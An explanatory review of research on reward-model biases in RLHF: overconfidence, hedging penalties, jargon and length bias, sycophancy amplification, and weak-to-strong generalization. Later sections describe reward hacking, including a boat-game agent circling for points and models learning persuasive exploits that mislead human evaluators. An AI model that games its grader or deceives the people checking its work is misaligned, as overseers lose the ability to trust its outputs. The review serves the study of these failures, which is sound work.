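
Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, removed all differences in content by having graders compare two copies of the same answer. They took preferred and rejected answers from a standard test of reward models and added a line to each copy stating the answer's confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. One copy had a random number from 7 to 10, and the other had one from 0 to 3.

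The graders consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when the test counted that answer as the worse of its pair. When the researchers attached high confidence numbers to the rejected answers and low ones to the preferred answers, the graders chose many more of the rejected answers.

Raters probably never taught the reward models this preference directly, because, as Leng and colleagues note, preference datasets generally lack answers with explicit confidence levels. The models must have generalised it from something else, perhaps the wording of ordinary answers. Generalisation can therefore spread a superficial preference as well as useful knowledge.

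The team tried two remedies. The first trains the grader to prefer high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The second leaves the grader alone and changes the reward during training to

r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

where r is the score of the answer without its confidence line, "average" is a running average of recent scores and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. An answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 points by stating 90% confidence, and one that scores a point below average loses 0.8.

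In one test on school mathematics, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.26 with ordinary RLHF and 0.15 with the second remedy, which also raised accuracy slightly. However, both remedies use approval as a stand-in for correctness. That may work in mathematics, where graders often recognise a right answer. But in the painkiller example, most raters chose ibuprofen, so either remedy would probably reward the chatbot for recommending it more confidently.

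### Recent reward models

The graders in these studies are old by current standards. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four recent ones, including the leader on RewardBench 2, a widely used test of reward models. They also retested the OpenAssistant model from 2023. They set out how a grader that knows a subject should rank four kinds of answer:

correct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong

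The unhedged correct answer ranks first, since a needless hedge makes an answer less useful, and the unhedged wrong answer ranks last because nothing warns the reader that it might be wrong.

The hedge in the tests was always "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". The tests used school mathematics problems, exam questions in 57 subjects, quiz questions with plausible wrong answers and a mix of reasoning tasks. Each grader's accuracy was the share of comparisons in which it scored the correct answer above a wrong one. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

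| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | Prefers a hedged wrong answer to a plain wrong one, on exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (2023) | 9.4 | 37.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 2.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 6.1% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 28.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 2.4% |

An ideal grader would score close to 100% in the last column, since hedging a wrong answer improves it. Nearly every grader did much worse than chance on every set of questions. The one exception was the Allen AI grader, which rated the hedged wrong answer higher 63% of the time on quiz questions.

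Skywork-Llama-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2, scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged correct one on about 54% of exam questions and 73% of mathematics questions. The three Skywork graders also nearly always scored the unhedged version of a correct answer above the hedged version, even on questions where they had failed to pick out the correct answer, so the penalty for hedging depended little on whether they could identify it.

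The 2023 model had the smallest penalty, so the problem has not simply gone away in newer graders. But that model scored no better than chance in a separate mathematics test, and a grader that cannot recognise correct answers has less accuracy to lose. Rushed human ratings may not be the main cause in the recent graders, since Skywork's developers used both people and AI systems to curate their preference data.

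### Removing a direction

Before a grader gives a score, it represents the answer internally as a long list of numbers. Fein and colleagues took answers that differed only in whether they contained the hedge. They averaged the lists for the hedged answers and for the plain ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction p, scaled to length 1, which points from plain towards hedged. They then removed that direction from each new list h before the grader calculated its score:

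h − (p · h) p

A toy grader shows how penalizing hedges can rank a wrong answer above a correct one. Suppose it represents each answer with two numbers: hedging, which is 1 for a hedged answer and 0 for a plain one, and correctness, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the score is twice the correctness minus three times the hedging, a hedged correct answer scores −1 and a plain wrong answer scores 0. Removing the hedging direction sets the hedging number to 0, so the correct answer now scores 2 and the wrong one still scores 0.

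The real graders improved similarly. The loss of accuracy from hedging fell to less than two points in all four recent models. The average score of all five graders on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%, so the correction did not visibly harm their performance elsewhere. The corrected graders still generally scored plain answers higher on questions they got right, but shifted towards hedged answers on questions they got wrong. Their scores apparently already contained some information about which questions they would get wrong, but the penalty on hedging had hidden it.

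The method also reduced length bias. The 2023 grader chose a correct mathematics answer over a wrong one 50% of the time when the correct answer was concise, but 84% when it was long-winded. The four recent graders had the opposite bias. Their developers had trained them not to favour long answers, and the Allen AI model's accuracy fell from 81% to 56% when the correct answer was long. Removing the length direction raised it to 76%.

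The same treatment did not fix sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions that each grader could answer correctly and added a user message suggesting a wrong answer. The graders preferred the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Most studies of sycophancy across training stages did not test graders directly. Fein and colleagues' test shows that recent graders can reward agreement even when they would otherwise have picked the right answer.

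Removing the direction for agreement also made some graders less likely to accept correct suggestions. On the mixed reasoning tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B accepted wrong suggestions 16% of the time, down from 37%. But on questions it would otherwise get wrong, correct suggestions helped only 17% of the time, down from 57%. In mathematics, the Allen AI model accepted wrong suggestions more often, and correct ones helped it less often.

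The graders' internal representations help explain the difference. The researchers trained a simple classifier on these representations to tell hedged answers from plain ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.81 and 1.00, but only 0.52 to 0.56 after they removed a single direction from the representations. Length gave broadly similar results, though more of the signal remained in some models. A classifier trained to tell agreement with a wrong claim from agreement with a right one scored only 0.49 to 0.77, even before any direction was removed. The graders seem to represent both kinds of agreement in much the same way, so there was no separate direction for the harmful kind.

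Hedging is easier to separate from an answer's content than agreement with the user is, because the same answer can be written with or without hedges. Whether an answer agrees with the user depends on what it says, and the user's suggestion is often useful evidence about what is right.

Some confidence signals are also useful. In another test, the researchers attached the labels "low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured how well the label a grader preferred correlated with whether the answer was correct. Removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B.

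Correcting one bias can also worsen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small chatbot with a recent grader and added a penalty for long answers. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), but the chatbot's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalising length discourages hedging. A developer who tracked only length would have counted this as a success. The hedging correction has not yet been tested in a similar way, since Fein and colleagues did not train a chatbot with it.

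### When a hedge deserves a penalty

Some penalty for hedging is reasonable. A chatbot that hedges everything leaves the user to do all the checking, and the hedging may serve mainly to avoid blame. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, penalizes excessive hedging. Each description can contain a few uncertain phrases without penalty, and longer descriptions are allowed more. Each additional phrase cuts the remaining reward by about 10%, so five extra phrases cut the total by 39%.

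Hedges may also be a poor guide to whether an answer is right. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that language models struggle to use them consistently. If "I think" precedes right and wrong answers equally often, dropping it removes no information about which answers are right. But the inconsistency may partly result from training that penalised hedges everywhere, in which case it does little to justify the penalty.

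How much doubt a chatbot should express depends on the cost of a mistake. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, answering is worthwhile when

p − λ(1 − p) > 0, or p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, which the paper suggests for homework help, the model should answer when its confidence is above 50%. With λ = 100, suggested for medical diagnosis, its confidence should be above 99%. With λ = 0, it should always guess. The same trade-off applies to hedging, which is less drastic than declining to answer.

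This scheme needs someone or something to establish which answers are wrong. A rater who cannot tell sees that a hedge makes the answer vaguer and less satisfying, but not whether it is useful, because a hedge helps only when the answer is wrong. That rater will tend to mark down hedges on right and wrong answers alike, even if disliking needless hedges is sensible. A pharmacist would mark down "I'm not certain" when the chatbot correctly recommends paracetamol to the patient with the sore back, and give it some credit when the chatbot wrongly recommends ibuprofen.

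Most of these experiments also used stock phrases or numbers, the least informative kind of hedge. "Ask a pharmacist first, because ibuprofen can interact with blood pressure tablets" also expresses doubt, but the patient learns from it what to check and why. Raters and graders may well rate such a warning more favorably than "I'm not entirely sure", so the results for stock phrases cannot show how much a grader would discourage the most useful kind of caution.

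## Where the reward model departs from its raters

Reward models don't reproduce their raters' judgments exactly, but the objection to quick ratings depends on a model having the same blind spots as its raters. Reward models have penalized stock hedges, for example, much more heavily than the mild dislike in the preference data would suggest. A reward model can add errors that its raters never made, and it may also catch errors that they missed.

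### Features that graders like more than people do

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared automated graders with people on five features of AI writing: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to contain more of it, then rewrote the results to remove it. Each pair consisted of these two rewrites, so its answers differed mainly in that feature. In one jargon pair, one answer said "healthy blood pressure" and the other said "hemodynamic homeostasis".

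Three people judged each pair. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the same pairs and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. On average, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

Some of the 39.4% is probably noise. In the rater studies described earlier, two people typically agreed on about 73% of comparisons, so a vote of three could easily go either way on a close pair. But noise in the human votes would only pull their correlation towards zero, not make people lean slightly against features that the graders favoured.

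Flattery was a partial exception, because the reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, roughly half the time. But they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of those pairs. Random choices would disagree on 50%, so the models and people often preferred different answers despite their similar overall rates. The team also tested three general language models as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), which chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time.

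### How a slight lean becomes a rule

Bharadwaj and colleagues then examined 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train the four graders. When only one of the two answers contained a list, the answer with the list had won 65.5% of the time. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these rates correspond to leads of 0.64 points for a list and 0.18 for jargon. A lead of 0.18 matters little when two answers differ in many other ways. But if two answers are otherwise equal, the reward model scores the one with jargon higher every time, even though raters prefer it only 54% of the time.

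The grader may still have summarised its raters' preferences accurately, since a lead of 0.18 correctly predicts a 54% preference. The exaggeration comes from always picking the higher-scoring answer, as developers do when they use a grader to select the best of several answers. Real graders are less extreme because they also score other details. In the controlled pairs, they scored the answer with a list higher 89.5% of the time and the longer answer higher 60.1% of the time.

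The raters' preference may also have had a different cause. In ordinary preference data, an answer full of technical terms may come from a better-informed writer, and raters may reward the knowledge. A reward model that cannot separate the two will reward the terms as well. In the controlled pairs, people liked jargon less than the training data suggested, which fits this explanation, but they liked lists more. Different people judged the two sets of answers, and the training data came from several sources, so some of these differences may be between groups of raters.

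To correct the graders, the team took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and trained the graders to score this new version below the winner. Conflicts with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest drops for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points). But conflicts rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The graders had not favoured those two features more than people did, so the correction made them penalise the features too much.

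### Small errors in polished answers

These pairs differed in style and hardly at all in accuracy. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test in which style and accuracy can favor different answers. In one example, the answers explain Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead. A grader gave 4.48 points to an answer that correctly said the cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same answer with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", and 4.66 to a longer version with the same mistake. The grader's scores imply that raters would choose the long wrong answer over the correct one about 54% of the time.

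The test has 1,327 prompts covering chat, mathematics, code and safety. For chat, the researchers had GPT-4o write correct answers and then insert factual errors, and people checked both versions. For mathematics and code, they sampled many answers from GPT-4o and used known solutions and automatic tests to find a right one and a wrong one. Because the same model wrote both answers, a grader cannot succeed just by recognising the better writer. Each answer comes in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting. In the "hard" comparisons, the wrong answer has the richer style.

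In 2024, one of the best graders was right in 70.1% of all comparisons but only 46.6% of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. Scores have since improved. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) reported 87.1% across all comparisons, and *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) reported 76.1% for a grader with 8 billion parameters.

The smaller grader did best on obvious flaws and worst on a kind that usually takes scrutiny to find. It scored 92.4% on safety, 75.9% on mathematics, 73.1% on chat and 63.2% on code. Most of the safety pairs set a refusal against a dangerous answer, which anyone can tell apart at a glance, while finding a bug in code means following what the program does.

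If hurried raters caught one factual error in five, as the crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study did, and guessed on the other pairs, they would choose the correct answer 60% of the time. The grader's chat score of 73.1% suggests that it catches some errors such raters would miss. The comparison is very rough, though, and the inserted errors may have been easier to spot than those in that study. The grader had also learned from detailed judgments written by a much larger AI model, so it did not necessarily become skilled by generalizing from what raters noticed.

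Style still skews the scores of many reward models in use. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, tested five openly available reward models, which averaged 52.5% on the hard comparisons. The researchers then edited the last step of each model, which turns its internal representation into a score, to weaken the influence of features such as length and confidence. This raised the average to 60.8%.

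Another test used public votes on pairs of chatbot answers in which style conflicted with the voters' choice. The five graders agreed with the voters on only 33% of these pairs before the edit, and on 51% after it. Any grader that follows style would do badly on pairs selected this way, so 33% is a poor estimate of how often the graders agree with people in general.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

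A grader may pick the better answer for the wrong reason, such as its formatting. Scores alone don't show this, but some recent graders write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Wang and colleagues compared such reasons with those of human experts. They took pairs of responses from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts explain their choices, and had GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points. Nineteen language models then judged the same pairs and listed their five most important reasons. Another model matched these reasons to the experts' points, using each reason at most once.

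In one comparison, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. The experts preferred the second answer. They noted that the first left out the game's name and exceeded the limit, and that the second omitted the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, chose the same answer as the experts. The larger model, o3, counted the characters and identified the missing name, and it matched three of the experts' four points. The smaller o3-mini matched none of them. The reasons it gave were the second answer's emoji, its clear labels, and its statement that it kept to the limit.

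Over the whole test, the two models chose the experts' preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini matched almost 50% fewer of the experts' reasons. Even the best models matched about 40% of them. That figure somewhat understates their ability, because models got no credit for finding real flaws the experts had not mentioned. Experts' explanations are also an imperfect standard, since people can give confident reasons for choices they never made. The reasons a model writes down may not be what determined its verdict either.

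A grader that relies on an answer's claim that it kept to the limit would give a high score to any answer that makes the claim. Its verdicts could look excellent on existing pairs but fail once a policy learned to write such claims.

When Wang and colleagues rewarded a grader only for correct verdicts, its reasons matched the experts' less and less during training. They then multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for matching reasons, so the grader needed both to earn a high reward. This raised the match from 25% to 37% and improved accuracy by 3 points on RM-Bench and by 7 on JudgeBench, another test of graders.

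Chen and colleagues also found that rewarding only the verdict encouraged graders to rely on length and formatting and then invent criteria to justify the choice. They attribute this to the way training compares outputs within a group. If all eight of a grader's judgments of one pair reach the correct verdict, they earn the same reward, so training does not favour a judgment based on counting the characters over one based on the emoji. If matching reasons also count, the first might get 0.75 and the second 0, so training can favour the first.

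Their grader first lists the differences between two answers and marks each as important or superficial. It then turns the important ones into criteria and applies them. The researchers generated examples of this process with a large AI model and discarded every example whose verdict disagreed with the original label. This filter removes careless reasoning when the label is right. But in the painkiller example, where the label favours ibuprofen, it would discard an explanation that correctly described the risk to the kidneys. Checking reasons can stop a grader from taking shortcuts to the raters' verdict, but it doesn't help when the raters were wrong.

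### Biases that move

When developers find that a grader rewards a superficial feature, they often try to remove that reward. The experiment with a length penalty showed that a policy's answers may then become shorter, more confident and less accurate. Correcting one bias redirects training towards another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution.

A small calculation with made-up numbers shows how this can happen even if the other bias stays the same. Suppose long answers tend to sound less confident because they have room for caveats, with a correlation of −0.5. A grader gives one point for each standard deviation of extra length and one for each standard deviation of extra confidence. If both features follow a normal distribution and the drift penalty has a weight of 1, full training raises each by

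1 − 0.5 = 0.5 standard deviations

because the reward for each feature holds the other back. If developers remove the reward for length, confidence rises by a full standard deviation, twice as much as before, while length falls by half of one. The reward for confidence has not changed, but nothing is working against it any more.

A test on a fixed set of answers would miss this, because it would show only that the grader no longer rewards length and rewards confidence no more than before. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can show whether a bias is gone or has instead moved or been overcorrected. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer, because these cases differ in what the policy goes on to write.

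Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported the evidence needed to rule out substitution. Some of those corrections may still have worked. To check whether a correction works, they recommend using the corrected grader to train at least two policies or select from their outputs, then reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

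The later study by Liu, Miao and colleagues did some of this. They used one of their edited graders to choose among answers from two small chatbots and to train the chatbots. Needless length and sycophancy fell, and an AI judge rated overall quality about the same. But confidence was not one of their three main measures, so they could have missed a shift towards more confident answers.

### The case for a grader that surpasses its raters

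So far, the departures have mostly been for the worse. They may also be for the better, because a reward model inherits knowledge, including medical knowledge, from its underlying language model. Raters therefore don't have to teach it medicine, only show it that they want correct answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes this as eliciting what the model already knows.

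Suppose raters mark down many kinds of obvious error, such as wrong dates, bad arithmetic and a tenfold overdose of paracetamol. A reward model could learn each kind separately. But if the model it is built on already represents whether a statement is true, "contains an error" is a simpler rule that explains all these labels. A reward model that learned this rule would also mark down errors that no rater had noticed, such as advice to take ibuprofen with an ACE inhibitor. Quick ratings could then be enough to train it, if raters judged the obvious cases correctly.

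### From easy problems to hard ones

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested this idea on a dataset of competition mathematics problems ranked from level 1 to level 5. They trained graders only on levels 1 to 3, with labels showing which steps of a solution were correct. The graders then scored solutions to level 4 and 5 problems, for which they had seen no labels.

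To test whether the scores helped, the researchers had a model write many solutions to each problem. They compared choosing the most common answer with counting each solution's vote in proportion to its score. Weighting the votes helped at every level of difficulty, especially on the hard problems. With weighted voting over 1,024 solutions per problem, the larger model reached 52.5% on a test that covered all levels. Simple voting over 256 solutions gave between 43% and 46%, though some of the difference may be due to the smaller number of solutions.

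Training a model with the grader brought much smaller gains on hard problems. The table shows the share of hard problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved. People labelled the steps in the first dataset, and an automatic method labelled those in the second.

| Training | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Example solutions to easy problems only | 12.2% | 14.9% |
| Plus reinforcement learning on easy problems, rewarding correct answers | 14.1% | 15.3% |
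| Plus reinforcement learning on all problems, using the grader's scores as well | 14.9% | 16.0% |

The test had roughly 270 hard problems, so in the last row the grader added only two or three solved problems. With another training method, adding hard problems on the second dataset lowered the result to 10.7%. The grader was clearly useful for choosing among solutions, but these figures are weak evidence that it could teach a model to solve harder problems.

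The approach also worked for choosing code. The team trained a grader on introductory programming problems and had it select from 16 attempts at harder ones. The larger model solved 10.7% of interview-level problems this way, up from 3.3% with one attempt.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found an even stronger effect in models that answer questions. They compared a model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy examples, after training on hard ones, and with no examples. Their measure is

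(easy − none) / (hard − none)

If accuracy is 50% with no examples, 60% after hard examples and 58% after easy ones, the easy examples have closed 80% of the gap. In the main experiments, easy examples closed 70% to 100% of the gap, sometimes with only ten examples in the prompt. Hase and colleagues conclude that the examples draw out knowledge the model already has, largely regardless of how hard the examples are.

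The effect weakened as the difference in difficulty grew. For college science questions, one method closed 74% of the gap with examples from eighth grade and 57% with examples from third grade. The researchers could not check what was in the models' original training data, so the models may have already seen some of the test questions. Grading is also a different task from answering questions, because an answer's length or friendliness can influence a grader as well as its correctness.

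The results in chess were less encouraging. Burns and colleagues trained models on the best first moves in easy puzzles, and the models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than any in training. On the hardest puzzles, rated above 2,000 Elo, they did no better than before training, or slightly worse. All the training labels were correct, so in this case training on easy puzzles did not give the models the knowledge they needed for hard ones.

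### Learning from a weaker supervisor

In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues trained a small model on correct labels, then used its answers, which included mistakes, as labels for a much larger model. They compared this larger model with one trained on correct labels. For example, if the small model scored 60%, the large model trained on its answers scored 65%, and the large model trained on correct labels scored 70%, then training on the small model's answers recovered half of the 10-point gap.

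The large models nearly always did better than the small ones that had labelled their data. On 22 language tasks, the largest often recovered more than half the gap. But reward models trained on ChatGPT preference data usually recovered about 10% of it, and almost never more than 20%.

Two changes together raised the reward-modelling figure to between 30% and 40%. The researchers first trained the large model on the text of the answers, without the preferences. They also stopped training at the best moment, but they chose that moment using the correct labels, which a developer facing a blind spot would not have. A third method, which rewards the large model for being confident even when it disagrees with a label, raised recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% in the most extreme pairing, but OpenAI acknowledged that it did not work on the preference data. EleutherAI, an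 AI research group, later tried several alternatives and found possible signs of consistent improvement only from a version of this method.

The "correct" labels in the reward-modelling test were themselves human preferences, so recovering the whole gap would have meant predicting raters as well as possible, including where they were wrong. Large graders had trouble recovering human preferences from a small model's imitation of them, but the test did not directly measure whether a grader trained on human ratings can notice what people miss.

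*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves that, for one kind of prediction problem, the stronger model's true error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the misfit, which is the amount by which the model fails to fit the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor's error is 10 and the misfit is 3, the stronger model's error is at most 7, while a model that copied the labels perfectly would have the same error as the supervisor.

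A grader can therefore surpass its raters only by disagreeing with them. But the graders that favoured jargon also disagreed with people, so disagreement alone doesn't show better judgment. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, add that the supervisor's errors remain a main limit, and that too much training makes the stronger model rely too heavily on the supervisor's labels.

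### When the hard cases have wrong labels

The studies of easy and hard problems left out hard cases that people label wrongly. Sun and colleagues assumed that labels on easy problems were of high quality, and they gave the grader no labels for the hard ones. Hase and colleagues likewise needed questions that people had labelled reliably. In preference data, raters also judge the hard cases, and where they share a blind spot, they label some flawed answers as better. Those labels are evidence against the rule "mark down errors", and the data fit the rule "mark down errors that an ordinary person would notice" better.

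Burns and colleagues tested how much the pattern of mistakes matters. In one experiment, they gave a simple model labels with a fixed error rate. The model became much more accurate than its labels when the errors were random, but hardly improved on its supervisor when the errors came from one it could imitate exactly. In another experiment, they made copying trivial by inserting the supervisor's verdict into each question as an opinion. The large model then recovered 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% without the inserted verdict. With the confidence method, it recovered about 5%, compared with about 80%.

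A large model can probably copy human blind spots more easily than it can copy a small model's errors. A language model has read countless statements by people who think ibuprofen is harmless, so it has a good basis for predicting that raters will approve of that claim. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic because their large models had no special knowledge of how small models go wrong. Their larger models copied the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones did.

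Learning the raters' blind spot may also do little to reduce a reward model's training penalty. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comparisons set a correct answer against one with a hidden drug error, and raters choose the flawed answer in 63 of those 100. A reward model that treats this like any other error might predict that only 10% of raters would choose the flawed answer. Its average training penalty on those 100 comparisons is 1.49, compared with 0.66 for a model that predicts 63%. Averaged over all 10,000 comparisons, the difference is only 0.008.

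A short training run might never pick up such a small difference, especially if the model already represents errors in general. More labels of this kind, or longer training, give the grader more chances to learn the exception. Burns and colleagues saw something similar on the preference data when the large model was much stronger than its supervisor. Within the first pass through the data, the large model's accuracy often rose and then fell as it learned the supervisor's mistakes.

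A developer might therefore do better to leave out subjects that raters cannot judge. Hase and colleagues found that when hard examples were mislabelled twice as often as easy ones, training on the easy examples could give better results on hard questions. This happened once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. When raters share a blind spot, most of their labels on a subject can be wrong.

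The developer could drop the lay raters' comparisons on drug interactions and rely on the grader to apply what it had learned from errors the raters could recognise. The developer would need to know which subjects are beyond the raters, but not which answers are wrong. This would remove the labels that teach the grader to approve of ibuprofen, although the ibuprofen answer would still earn points for its warmth and layout.

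## What training against the grader does

A slightly wrong score does no harm until developers train a policy to score highly. Training then applies the same small error to every answer. In the earlier calculation about missed errors, an answer with a flaw that 10% of raters noticed scored either 0.53 points above the correct answer or 0.20 points below it, depending on how the other raters leaned. Training would make the chatbot more likely to repeat the flaw in the first case and less likely in the second.

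### From a small gap to a common flaw

If training perfectly maximises the grader's score minus the drift penalty, each answer ends up with a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(k × score)

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia, uses this standard result to work out when a bad habit spreads. Here k measures optimization pressure and equals 1/β, where β is the weight on the drift penalty in the earlier formulas. (The paper itself writes k as β.)

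Suppose 20% of the starting model's answers contain the flaw, odds of 1 to 4. With k = 5, a gap of +0.53 multiplies those odds by e^2.65, or about 14, so the flaw appears in 78% of answers. A gap of −0.20 multiplies them by e^−1, or about 0.37, so the flaw appears in 8%. In the comparisons that produced the +0.53 gap, raters preferred the flawed answer only 63% of the time, so the trained chatbot makes the mistake more often than they would have chosen it.

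| Optimization pressure (k) | Flaw scores 0.53 higher | Flaw scores 0.20 lower | Flaw scores 0.53 higher, but 1% of starting answers are warm and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 30% | 17% | 29% |
| 5 | 78% | 8% | 65% |
| 10 | 98% | 3% | 45% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 0.5% | 3% |

In the last column, raters like the flawed answer for its warmth, not its flaw. A warm, correct answer scores 0.85 points higher than a plain, correct one, so it also scores higher than the warm, flawed one. Moderate training still makes the flaw more common, because warm, flawed answers start out 20 times as common as warm, correct ones. Harder training eventually favours the answer with the top score, and the flaw almost disappears. The flaw cannot disappear this way when raters like the flaw itself, because no correct answer then has the same appeal.

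Shapira and colleagues prove a general rule that covers all three columns. The change in how often a behaviour appears equals its covariance with the weight e^(k × score), divided by the average weight, both measured on the starting model's answers. In the 78% case, the covariance is 2.10 and the average weight is 3.63, so the rise is 58 percentage points. They also show that a few answers with extremely high scores can reverse the direction of change as pressure grows, as the warm, correct answers do here.

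Under this rule, training amplifies a habit only if the starting model already has it to some degree. With the same gap and pressure, a flaw that starts in 0.1% of answers would end up in only 1.4% of them.

Developers can select for high reward-model scores without any training, by generating several answers and keeping the one that scores highest. If 20% of answers are flawed and flawed answers always score higher than sound ones, however slightly, the kept answer will be flawed 59% of the time when chosen from 4 and 97% of the time when chosen from 16.

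### How raters' bias creates the gap

Shapira and colleagues study agreement with a user's false belief. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can train a grader to score agreement higher or lower. They average, over all such pairs, the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula and the data are unlimited, this average equals the average difference between the grader's scores for the agreeing and correcting answers. If the choices fit the formula less well, the difference still has the expected sign as long as the raters' bias is large enough compared with the errors of fit.

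The average score can mislead, because agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still score lower on average. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers are subtle and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are blatant flattery and win 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons. But measured in log-odds against the correction, the subtle answers score +0.41 and the blatant ones −4.60, for an average of −0.09.

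A developer who checked only that average would expect training to reduce sycophancy slightly. Under the formula with k = 5, agreement instead rises from 20% of answers to 63%, and nearly all of it is subtle. Blatant flattery pulls the average down, but training removes it and leaves the subtle kind that raters let through.

The paper suggests that raters might favour agreement because they find a supportive answer kinder or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. The contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment fits this prediction but is not conclusive.

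### A test of the rule, and a proposed penalty

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real graders reward agreement, using questions from Anthropic's 2023 sycophancy tests, in which a user suggests an answer or challenges one. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three public graders, all trained on human comparisons, scored the answers. The answers written to support the user had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

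The researchers next had a different model write N answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on prompts where correction had scored higher. One grader can therefore make a chatbot more sycophantic on some questions and less on others, which may help explain why Anthropic's grader had mixed effects in 2023. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version before it.

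The 30% to 40% may reflect more than a preference for agreement. The instructions to support the user probably also changed the tone of the answers, and the team did not control for length or sentiment. A few prompts involved no error, such as when a user asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and guesses blue.

The paper proposes subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any answer that endorses a user's false claim. The amount is just large enough to stop training from making such answers more common. If answers with the flaw score 0.53 higher, for example, the penalty is 0.53, which keeps their share at 20% but does not reduce it. Shapira and colleagues prove that this changes the trained policy as little as possible while preventing any increase, but they have not tried it in training. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement and to know when the user is wrong,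 and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. To penalise hidden drug errors this way, a developer would first have to detect them reliably, which would already remove the blind spot.

### Obvious and persuasive exploits

A policy that exploits its grader may produce answers that people reject at a glance. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, list several older cases like this. A program trained to play a boat game circled and hit the same target repeatedly. A model trained to raise a standard automatic score for summaries wrote barely readable ones. Another, trained on upvotes from a question-and-answer site, wrote long, lower-quality answers.

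These exploits are obvious enough that a developer who looks at a few outputs can see something has gone wrong and change the reward. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's reply that people would notice a misbehaving system early and redesign it.

A persuasive exploit raises the grader's score and also convinces the people who check the output. It is harder for a policy to find, because the policy is trained on the grader's scores, not the checkers' verdicts. The policy finds one only if something that works on the grader happens to work on people too. That is most likely when the grader and the checkers have the same weaknesses, as the objection to quick ratings predicts. Developers are as open to persuasion as anyone else, so they could mistake such an exploit for progress.

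### A test with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF produces persuasive exploits, using two 7-billion-parameter models. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In a programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. Evaluators had ten minutes to assess the program and could run it on their own tests.

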